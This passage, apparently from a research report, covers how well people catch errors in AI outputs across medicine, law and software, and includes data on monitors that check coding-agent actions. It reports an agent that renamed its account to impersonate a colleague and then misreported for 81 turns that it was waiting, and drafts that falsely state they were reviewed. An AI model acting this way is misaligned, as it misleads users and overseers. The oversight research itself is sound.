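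These percentages measure whether workers noticed the error, not whether they then typed the right value, so the correction rates could be lower. Timing would not have identified the careless judgements, because workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not.

Among the 1,230 participants who had answered the survey, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. A company that picked sceptics as reviewers could therefore lose accuracy if its software was already accurate. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows which conditions change how people review suggestions, but not whether people would have done better without them.

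In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians to mark medical concepts, such as procedures, in patients' notes and match each one to an entry in a large standard vocabulary. When the clinicians found the concepts themselves and software only recommended entries, they generally learned when to rely on it and when to use their own judgement. But when the software had already marked the concepts and filled in the entries, they accepted markings that should not have been there and added fewer of their own. Adding fewer markings resembles an error of omission, perhaps because a page that already has marks can look finished.

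The document-processing company Hyperscience ran a small test in which staff worked with fields pre-filled with the software's guesses, half of which were wrong. It reports that staff made 9 per cent more errors than they did with empty fields, and saved no time.

### Drafts that people sign

A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply to a patient has to judge several sentences at once. The draft can contain a wrong fact or leave out something the patient urgently needs to know.

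Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 primary-care doctors in a simulation. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each doctor reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice about Covid vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one attributed a child's diabetic emergency to a stomach bug.

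PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one fixed all four. In a survey afterwards, 90 per cent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65 per cent missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in place. A doctor who edits a draft has therefore not necessarily checked it. The doctors all had a draft to work from, so the simulation can't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves.

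Doctors in ordinary practice seem much less willing to accept drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In three pilots in working clinics, staff used 12 to 36 per cent of the drafts, and in one of these pilots they used only 2.6 per cent with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that doctors had to edit nearly every draft before sending it.

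Part of the difference may come from the workflow that Hu and colleagues describe, in which clinicians choose whether to start with the AI's draft or write a reply from scratch, so the draft isn't the default in the way a pre-filled field is. The drafts may also have been easy to reject because they weren't very useful. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, in which drafts often missed the clinical context and could create extra editing.

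Even when people use few of the drafts, the ones they send may be unsafe. A doctor might discard several harmless drafts for being too long, then send a dangerous one because it read well. Hu and colleagues cite a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7 per cent of drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. A clinic would have to check sent messages against the patients' records to know how many such drafts reach patients.

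A draft can include a pre-filled statement that someone has checked it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024) reproduces a draft that ended with a statement that it "was reviewed and edited by" the sender, before the sender had done either. The doctor in this case wrote a much shorter reply, but if another doctor had sent the draft unread, the patient would still have been told that it had been reviewed and edited.

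*For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes up medical appointments, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. This is a far better result than in the simulation with patient messages. A likely reason is that speech recognition often turns a word into one that makes no sense in the sentence, so the reader notices it without looking anything up.

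Newer AI scribes listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and write the whole note. They can leave out a symptom and still produce a note that reads well. *For the record* points out that catching an omission means recognising what is absent. The people who checked lists of homes could compare their list with the street, but a doctor checking a note at the end of the day may have only her memory of the appointment. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would add up to 90 minutes for 20 patients.

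Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should follow errors after the doctor has signed the note. If the note omits a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that anyone discussed it. If the note gives a wrong dose, the next medication list may repeat it, and other software may then use the note as a source. The number of wrong notes therefore understates the harm when later records copy from them.

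Pilots of AI scribes do not always measure the accuracy of the note the physician signs. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of them for omissions, invented content and other errors, and judged how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. These ratings describe the quality of the draft. The vendor also reported how much of the text physicians had changed, but rewriting a clumsy paragraph raises that figure more than correcting a dose does.

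### Why agreement between reviewers can mislead

When no reference answer exists, researchers often ask two people to review the same items and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. This works for Harris's coders because none of them saw another's code. Beck and colleagues note that several studies reporting high quality from pre-annotation relied on agreement, which may overstate quality if the same suggestion influenced all the annotators. They also cite evidence that errors made with pre-annotation are more systematic, while those made by people working alone are more random. Two people are therefore more likely to agree on a wrong answer when both have seen it as a suggestion.

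Suppose two clerks separately review the same 10,000 fields, of which the software got 500 wrong. As in the earlier example, each fixes 40 per cent of the errors and introduces errors into 1 per cent of the correct fields, so each is 96.05 per cent accurate. If they miss errors independently, both will approve the same wrong value in 180 fields. They will agree on about 95.7 per cent of the fields.

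Now suppose two clerks type the fields into blank boxes, each with the same accuracy of 96.05 per cent, and their mistakes are random typing errors that never produce the same wrong value. They will agree on only about 92.3 per cent of the fields, but every value they agree on will be right. The first pair agrees more often although its work is no more accurate, and 180 of the values it agrees on are wrong. If the first pair had approved every pre-filled value without reading it, they would have agreed on 100 per cent of the fields and been 95 per cent accurate.

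The same problem arises with drafts. In the simulation with cancer patients' messages, doctors' replies became more consistent when they had AI drafts to work from. The drafts may have reminded them all of the same good advice, or the doctors may all have copied the same omissions. Either would make the replies more consistent, but someone who reads the messages afresh, without having seen the drafts, can tell which happened.

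Scoring software against fields that people approved after seeing its answers causes a related error. If the first clerk's work were the reference, the 300 mistakes she accepted would count as right and the 95 correct fields she wrongly changed would count as wrong. Software that is 95 per cent accurate would appear to be 97.05 per cent accurate, which is her acceptance rate. Beck and colleagues warn that such errors can also end up in the data used to train later systems. If that happened here, the next version of the software would be trained to treat the 300 mistakes as correct answers.

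## Doctors and court reviewers checking machine recommendations

The online workers who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues were not experts in emissions accounting, whereas radiologists who check software's grading of mammograms have years of training in reading them. Experiments with doctors suggest that experience helps, but that even very experienced people approve many wrong outputs. In one of the more encouraging studies, the reviewers were law students, who could check each recommendation against a quoted passage.

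### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The usual benchmark is an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

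| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half of those mammograms wrong.

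The table compares radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right with their accuracy when it was wrong, but it doesn't compare reading with and without AI. Radiologists misgrade some mammograms even without AI, so the drop from 82 to 46 per cent probably overstates how much the wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy.

Even when the system suggested the right category, the radiologists gave a wrong one about a fifth of the time (first column). The very experienced group corrected 45.5 per cent of the system's errors and wrongly overrode 17.7 per cent of its correct suggestions. At those rates the break-even point is 72 per cent, so their review would lower the accuracy of any system better than that, though the rates might well change with a better system.

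Sánchez considers the experiment good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not a measure of how often it misleads them at work. The AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result.

In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the British breast-screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. Missing a cancer because the AI did not flag it is an error of omission. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so this result also gives little indication of how often such misses happen.

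In actual screening the software is right far more often, and it can help radiologists find more cancers even though its errors can mislead them. In the MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do.

### Heart sounds and a machine that gets worse

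*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a machine that has been working well starts to fail. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were junior doctors working under supervision, and 11 were more experienced.

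Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, also shown as graphs, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96 per cent, but it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the graphs also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was broken. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half classified each sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

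Accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, so 58 per cent is also the correction rate for that block. There were only two possible answers, so tossing a coin would have corrected half the errors, and the rate is less impressive than it looks beside the radiologists' lower figures.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help, although that step has reduced over-reliance in some other experiments. In the last block, participants who answered first ended up with 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The unaided first answers were about as accurate as they had been at the start. Because there were only two options and the AI was always wrong, participants who switched to its answer had first identified the sound correctly.

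Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell over the session, sooner than their trust in the system did, although those answers were no less accurate. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a doctor classifies 75 per cent of sounds correctly by herself. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she will disagree with it on 30 per cent of sounds when it is 90 per cent accurate and on 75 per cent when it is always wrong. She can infer from the growing disagreement that one of them is doing badly, but not which one. Since she has read that the AI is 96 per cent accurate, she may well conclude that she is the one making the mistakes.

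Only six participants mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5 per cent reported noticing it when asked directly about changes in the system. People can therefore correct a fair number of individual errors without realising that the system has broken down, so they are unreliable at alerting the hospital to the failure even when their corrections give patients some protection.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and AI together should do better than the AI alone, and they should do no worse than the person would have done unaided. In the first of four blocks, participants failed the first standard, since they got 81 per cent right and the AI got 90. In the other three, they beat the AI but failed the second standard because they did worse than unaided participants.

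The right standard for doctors reviewing software recommendations depends on who would decide without the review. A clinic that would otherwise let the software decide needs the reviewed decisions to be more accurate than the software's, while one that would otherwise rely on the doctor needs them to be at least as accurate as her unaided decisions. Either standard can be too easy to meet. Any doctor can outperform software that is always wrong, and a doctor who approves everything from excellent software will do better than she would alone. A hospital that can't predict when its software will fail has reason to apply both standards.

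The experiment exaggerates the problem in some ways. A real system's accuracy rarely drops from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases, and a doctor seeing a patient in person has more information than a recording provides. But she is also busier, and a slower decline could be harder to notice. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may also explain part of the fall in participants' performance. Participants' experience had no detectable effect on the results, but with only 11 experienced doctors, the study could easily have missed one.

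### Faulty advice from a language model

The heart-sound system gave a one-word answer, whereas a language model can suggest a diagnosis and give reasons for it, so the doctor has more text in which to spot a mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of language model advice from the summer of 2025, with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The trial's entry on MedPath lists Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences as the principal investigator.

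All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary reference material and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. Half the doctors received the recommendations as the model wrote them, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

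Three other doctors, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The participating doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with faulty advice.

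Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the whole loss fell on the other three, the faulty advice lowered first-choice accuracy on those cases by about 29 points, from roughly 90 to 62 per cent, and the doctors still got most of them right.

The trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained doctors to compare with. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the faulty advice made doctors do worse than they would have alone or the unaltered advice raised the other group's scores.

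Showing physicians more of a model's reasoning does not necessarily help them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed cases of rare blood disease, then saw a model's answer and tried again. When the model's response was biased, their second answers were often no better than their first, or worse. Seeing the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce this effect. Yet the physicians tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or poor, so at least some seem to have sensed a problem without finding the right diagnosis. The estimates are very imprecise.

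The source of the advice may matter less than its content. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the machine

Doctors also see what happens to their patients, so they could learn over time that a system is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were practising doctors. The recruitment platform selected them by profession and the researchers asked them to confirm it, but nobody checked their licences.

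Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive, but both groups responded identically. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered either way. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers counted the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the right answer.

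| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Participants followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, they withheld an effective drug from nearly half of the patients labelled less sensitive. Their general attitudes to AI, and how reliable they thought this one was, made no measurable difference to how they used the drug.

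Participants who followed the labels also saw little of the evidence against them. In the first experiment, a typical participant left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. But lack of evidence can't fully explain the participants' judgments. A typical participant gave the useless drug to 11 of the patients labelled less sensitive, of whom about eight recovered, and left 19 untreated, of whom about 13 recovered. The recovery rates were about the same, but participants gave the drug an average effectiveness rating of 47.

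Some participants may have taken "effective" to mean "most people who took it got better". They would then have rated the drug at about 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, which is close to the ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients. This would explain the high ratings of the useless drug, but not why the ratings differed between two groups that recovered at the same rate.

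Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the system. In practice, doctors would also know a patient's history. Still, no single patient's outcome could have shown that a label was wrong, since some "highly sensitive" patients will fail to recover even if the labels are accurate. A doctor could detect the error only by comparing recovery rates across dozens of cases, which people rarely do in their heads.

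### Law students checking debt judgments

A debt collector that sues someone in an American court can ask for a *default judgment* if the person doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases, so it is usually left to court staff to notice that a debt is too old or the amount is wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines how well staff find such defects and whether software could help.

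The court gets up to 30,000 of these requests a year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues had law students re-examine 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. At least three students checked each case, and the study used the majority answer as the reference.

They found that the court should not have issued 4 per cent of the judgments, because of defects such as a missed legal deadline. In 10 per cent the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32 per cent the collector should have corrected its paperwork first. In a sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court had rejected none on these grounds. Six cases are too few to estimate a correction rate, but the human alternative to the software was clearly not a careful check.

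The software, called the Default Assistant, first retrieves the relevant pages and extracts quotations and tables. It then looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find. GPT-4.1, a language model, then marks the requirement as "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and writes a short explanation. The reviewer sees the recommendation with its quotations and can open each cited page with the passage highlighted. For the date of a last payment, for example, she would see the sentence in the complaint that states it.

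The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes with a court attorney. They randomly assigned the students to review cases with or without the assistant. Both groups had the same files and checklist, and up to ten minutes per case. The main comparison uses 204 case reviews from each condition. The total of 408 is about half of the 792 reviews that 66 students would produce if each reviewed 12 cases.

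Students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster on the average requirement. Most requirements are easy, so accuracy across all seven already averaged about 88 per cent without the assistant. With it, accuracy rose to about 94 per cent, which eliminated nearly half of the errors.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
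|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and legal deadline | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

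On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did better than either the students or the assistant alone, which is complementarity. Their margin over the assistant was usually only about a point and was not statistically significant. By the standards from the heart-sound study, these students clearly did better than unaided ones but may not have improved on the assistant.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. For each requirement, they accepted only a few wrong recommendations that unaided students would have got right. The averages suggest that rejecting correct recommendations was as big a problem. In 100 decisions the assistant would be wrong about seven times, and if the students fixed at least four of those errors, no more than three would remain. Yet about six of their final answers were wrong, so they must have rejected around three correct recommendations.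 If the assistant were right 97 per cent of the time, rejecting correct recommendations at the same rate would add about as many errors as the assistant made.

Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Unaided students rejected 18 per cent of the cases that had no defect serious enough to prevent judgment, and assisted students rejected 9 per cent. Assisted students caught nine of 11 seriously defective cases, barely more than the eight that unaided students caught. The number of defects caught that should reduce the amount appears to have risen from 11 of 18 to 17, although Worledge and colleagues describe the corresponding change as one or two cases.

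Even the unaided students did far better on serious defects than the court had. They had a checklist, recent training and more than twice as long per case, so a court might gain a lot from those changes before buying any software. Worledge and colleagues make a similar point about the checklist and note that a tighter time limit could make the assistant more valuable. The students were new to the task and used the assistant for only a few hours. Court staff would know the work better but might check the citations less often after months of finding them correct. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court.

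### Why some errors were easier to catch

The law students had less professional experience than most of the doctors, so expertise alone doesn't explain why the students did well. Checking an answer also took more work in some studies than in others.

| Task | What the reviewer saw | How she could check it | How often the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | A suggested category | Grade the image again | 12 of 40 |
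| Heart sounds | "Normal" or "abnormal" | Listen again | 10% to 100%, by block |
| Written medical cases | Diagnostic recommendations | Work through the case | 3 of 6, in the group with faulty advice |
| Debt judgments | A recommendation with quoted evidence | Read the cited page | About 7% |

A radiologist who doubts a suggested category has to repeat the full task of grading the mammogram, and if it is hard to grade, she may still be just as unsure after a second look. A law student who doubts a date can read the highlighted sentence in a few seconds and see whether it gives that date. The assistant saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact, and Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks where checking an answer is quicker than finding it.

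Sánchez similarly suggests that results in medicine are mixed because some machine recommendations are easier to check than others. During a colonoscopy, software can mark a possible growth on the screen, and the doctor only has to look at that spot. In a trial with 685 patients, this raised the share in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40 to 55 per cent. Checking a full diagnosis, however, takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis because none of the trials tested it.

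The law study doesn't test it either, because every assisted student saw the quotations along with the recommendations, so their effects can't be separated. The machine was also right much more often than in the medical experiments, and it produced its errors without intervention, whereas researchers planted the errors in the mammogram and ChatGPT studies. A better test would give some reviewers the same recommendations without the quotations.

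Citations also don't show the reviewer what the software overlooked. If the software cites a complaint that gives the wrong payment date, a student who opens only the cited page will approve that date, even if a bank statement 40 pages later gives the correct one. "Not satisfied" can be harder to check than "satisfied" because there may be no page to cite for a document that seems to be missing.

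### When the machine is more accurate than the doctor

On some tasks the machine now far outperforms the person who would review it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that works through a simulated case by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

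The physicians worked alone, without specialist teams or the system, so the study doesn't show what would happen if they reviewed its diagnoses. But the scores indicate the most they could add. If a physician's errors were independent of the system's, she would be right on 36 per cent of the difficult cases it missed. Correcting all of those would raise accuracy from 83 to about 89 per cent, but changing just over 7 per cent of the system's right diagnoses to wrong ones would cancel that gain. If their errors overlap, the highest accuracy she could reach is below 89 per cent.

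An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, gave doctors access to a stronger model. Fifty doctors worked on six complex written cases, some using GPT-4 and ordinary references and others using the references alone. Median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors who used it missed most of the improvement it could have given them. The trial did not establish why. They may have written poor prompts, or they may have under-relied on the model by dismissing good suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

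Those doctors had to question the model themselves, so their results may not carry over to doctors who are given a finished diagnosis to approve. EconoTimes reports that in Microsoft's next study, patients at a Boston hospital will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will then compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones, so that study won't test how doctors review a finished diagnosis either.

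## Reviewing code, long answers and the actions of AI agents

The law students who checked debt judgments answered one narrow question at a time and could compare each recommendation with a highlighted sentence. A programmer who asks an AI agent for a new billing feature may get back several hundred lines of code. Many programs would do the job, so she has no single reference answer to compare the code with. She has to work out what the feature must do and then look for cases where the code does something else.

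That can take longer than the agent took to write the code. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time each one needs, and C is the time reviewers have. If a team has 40 hours a week for review and a change takes half an hour to read properly, it can review 80 changes a week. If its agents produce 240, it must leave two-thirds unread or spend ten minutes on each, and the log will show 240 approvals either way. Naito offers the inequality as an untested hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When a promotion leaves examiners less time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

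One approval also covers many decisions. If a piece of code contains 20 decisions and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the code has only a 67 per cent chance of being free of errors.

With agents, a bad decision can come long before its visible result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A manager who looked only at the latest report would have seen nothing wrong. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run.

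### Counting the errors that remain

A simple share of correct outputs says little about work like this, because a change with one small slip and a change with six serious faults both count as wrong. It is more useful to count the errors left after approval:

| What the person approves | Measure of approved accuracy | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| A code change | Defects remaining per approved change | A requirement the code breaks, even if every test passes |
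| A report or legal brief | Unsupported claims per approved document | A statement that the evidence does not support |
| An agent's action | Harmful actions per approved request | Damage the user did not ask for |

If the machine leaves an average of m errors in each output, and the reviewer removes a share c of them and adds n new ones, then

errors per approved output = m(1 − c) + n

If changes contain an average of three defects, and a reviewer removes 40 per cent of them but adds one new defect in every ten changes, an average of 1.9 defects per change remain. The formula assumes that she eventually approves every output. If she can reject a change outright, the company should also report how often she does so, since a reviewer who rejects nearly everything will also leave very few errors.

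Longer documents contain more claims that could be wrong, so an error rate per claim is useful too. If each citation in a brief has a 1 per cent chance of being false, a brief with 27 citations has a 24 per cent chance of containing at least one false citation. Severity needs a separate column, because otherwise deleting a customer database would count the same as overwriting a scratch file.

Review accuracy is hard to measure mainly because it requires knowing how many errors there were. A company learns about the defects that later cause trouble, so it knows only the minimum number. Researchers can plant defects and count how many the reviewers miss.

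### Programmers who missed silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people who knew some Python, most at an intermediate level, each used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

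Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, a correction rate of 39 per cent. Each of these changes started with one planted defect, so about 0.6 planted defects remained per approved change. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect.

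Very few participants simply waved the code through. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got:

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between checking something and checking something relevant. In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Some participants asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for, which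 left the choice of test to the agent that had made the mistake.

Some defects were much harder to fix than others. Participants fixed the refund error in nine of 12 cases, but fixed the code that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking in only one of 12. The overall fix rate of 39 per cent therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

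Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap doesn't show that participants would have caught the rest with five more minutes of reading. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Of the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they caught, and only one said the opposite.

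After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their correction rate then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They were no more likely to check than before, but more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

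The tasks were short, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to deserve much effort. People maintaining software they depend on might check more carefully, but they would also have far more code to read.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Coding agents also ask for permission to act, for example to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent.

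An acceptance rate this high suggests that users approve requests out of habit, but doesn't prove it, because the 3 per cent they reject could include every dangerous request or none. Users also reject requests for reasons unrelated to danger, such as changing their minds about what they want.

The 97 per cent rate is also limited to the requests that people still saw. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had set rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

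Anthropic therefore tested reviewers directly. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. They blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a language model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

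The automated check had missed only six of the commands that testers blocked. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but it would have interrupted people at every request. At their respective rates, testers would approve about 86 of every 100 dangerous requests and the automated check about 11.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with its own automated check. The testers worked in an artificial environment where their own files were not at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully than developers protecting their company's database. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose which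 mode to work in and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

The earlier post reports a worse result for the automated check. It missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real work at Anthropic and blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant, and Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems.

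### Citations that nobody looked up

In law, false citations have gone through several people before anyone noticed them. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to produce an outline for a brief, according to the C.D. Cal. (2025) order from the federal trial court for central California. He sent the outline to lawyers at a second firm, who put the material into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. Nine of the 27 were wrong, according to Above the Law's *law firms use artificial intelligence to earn very real 31k sanction* (2025).

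The next reader was the special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case. According to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025), he at first thought the citations were real and almost put them into an order. When he could not verify some of them, he raised the problem with the lawyers. Berman notes that their corrected brief still contained false citations. The special master ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

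The second firm built on the first one's work, so their approvals were not two independent checks, and neither firm looked up the citations. Looking up a citation takes minutes and needs little judgement, so the case is better evidence of whether people check than of whether they can recognise an error.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It held 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, who may have had no reviewer. But more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

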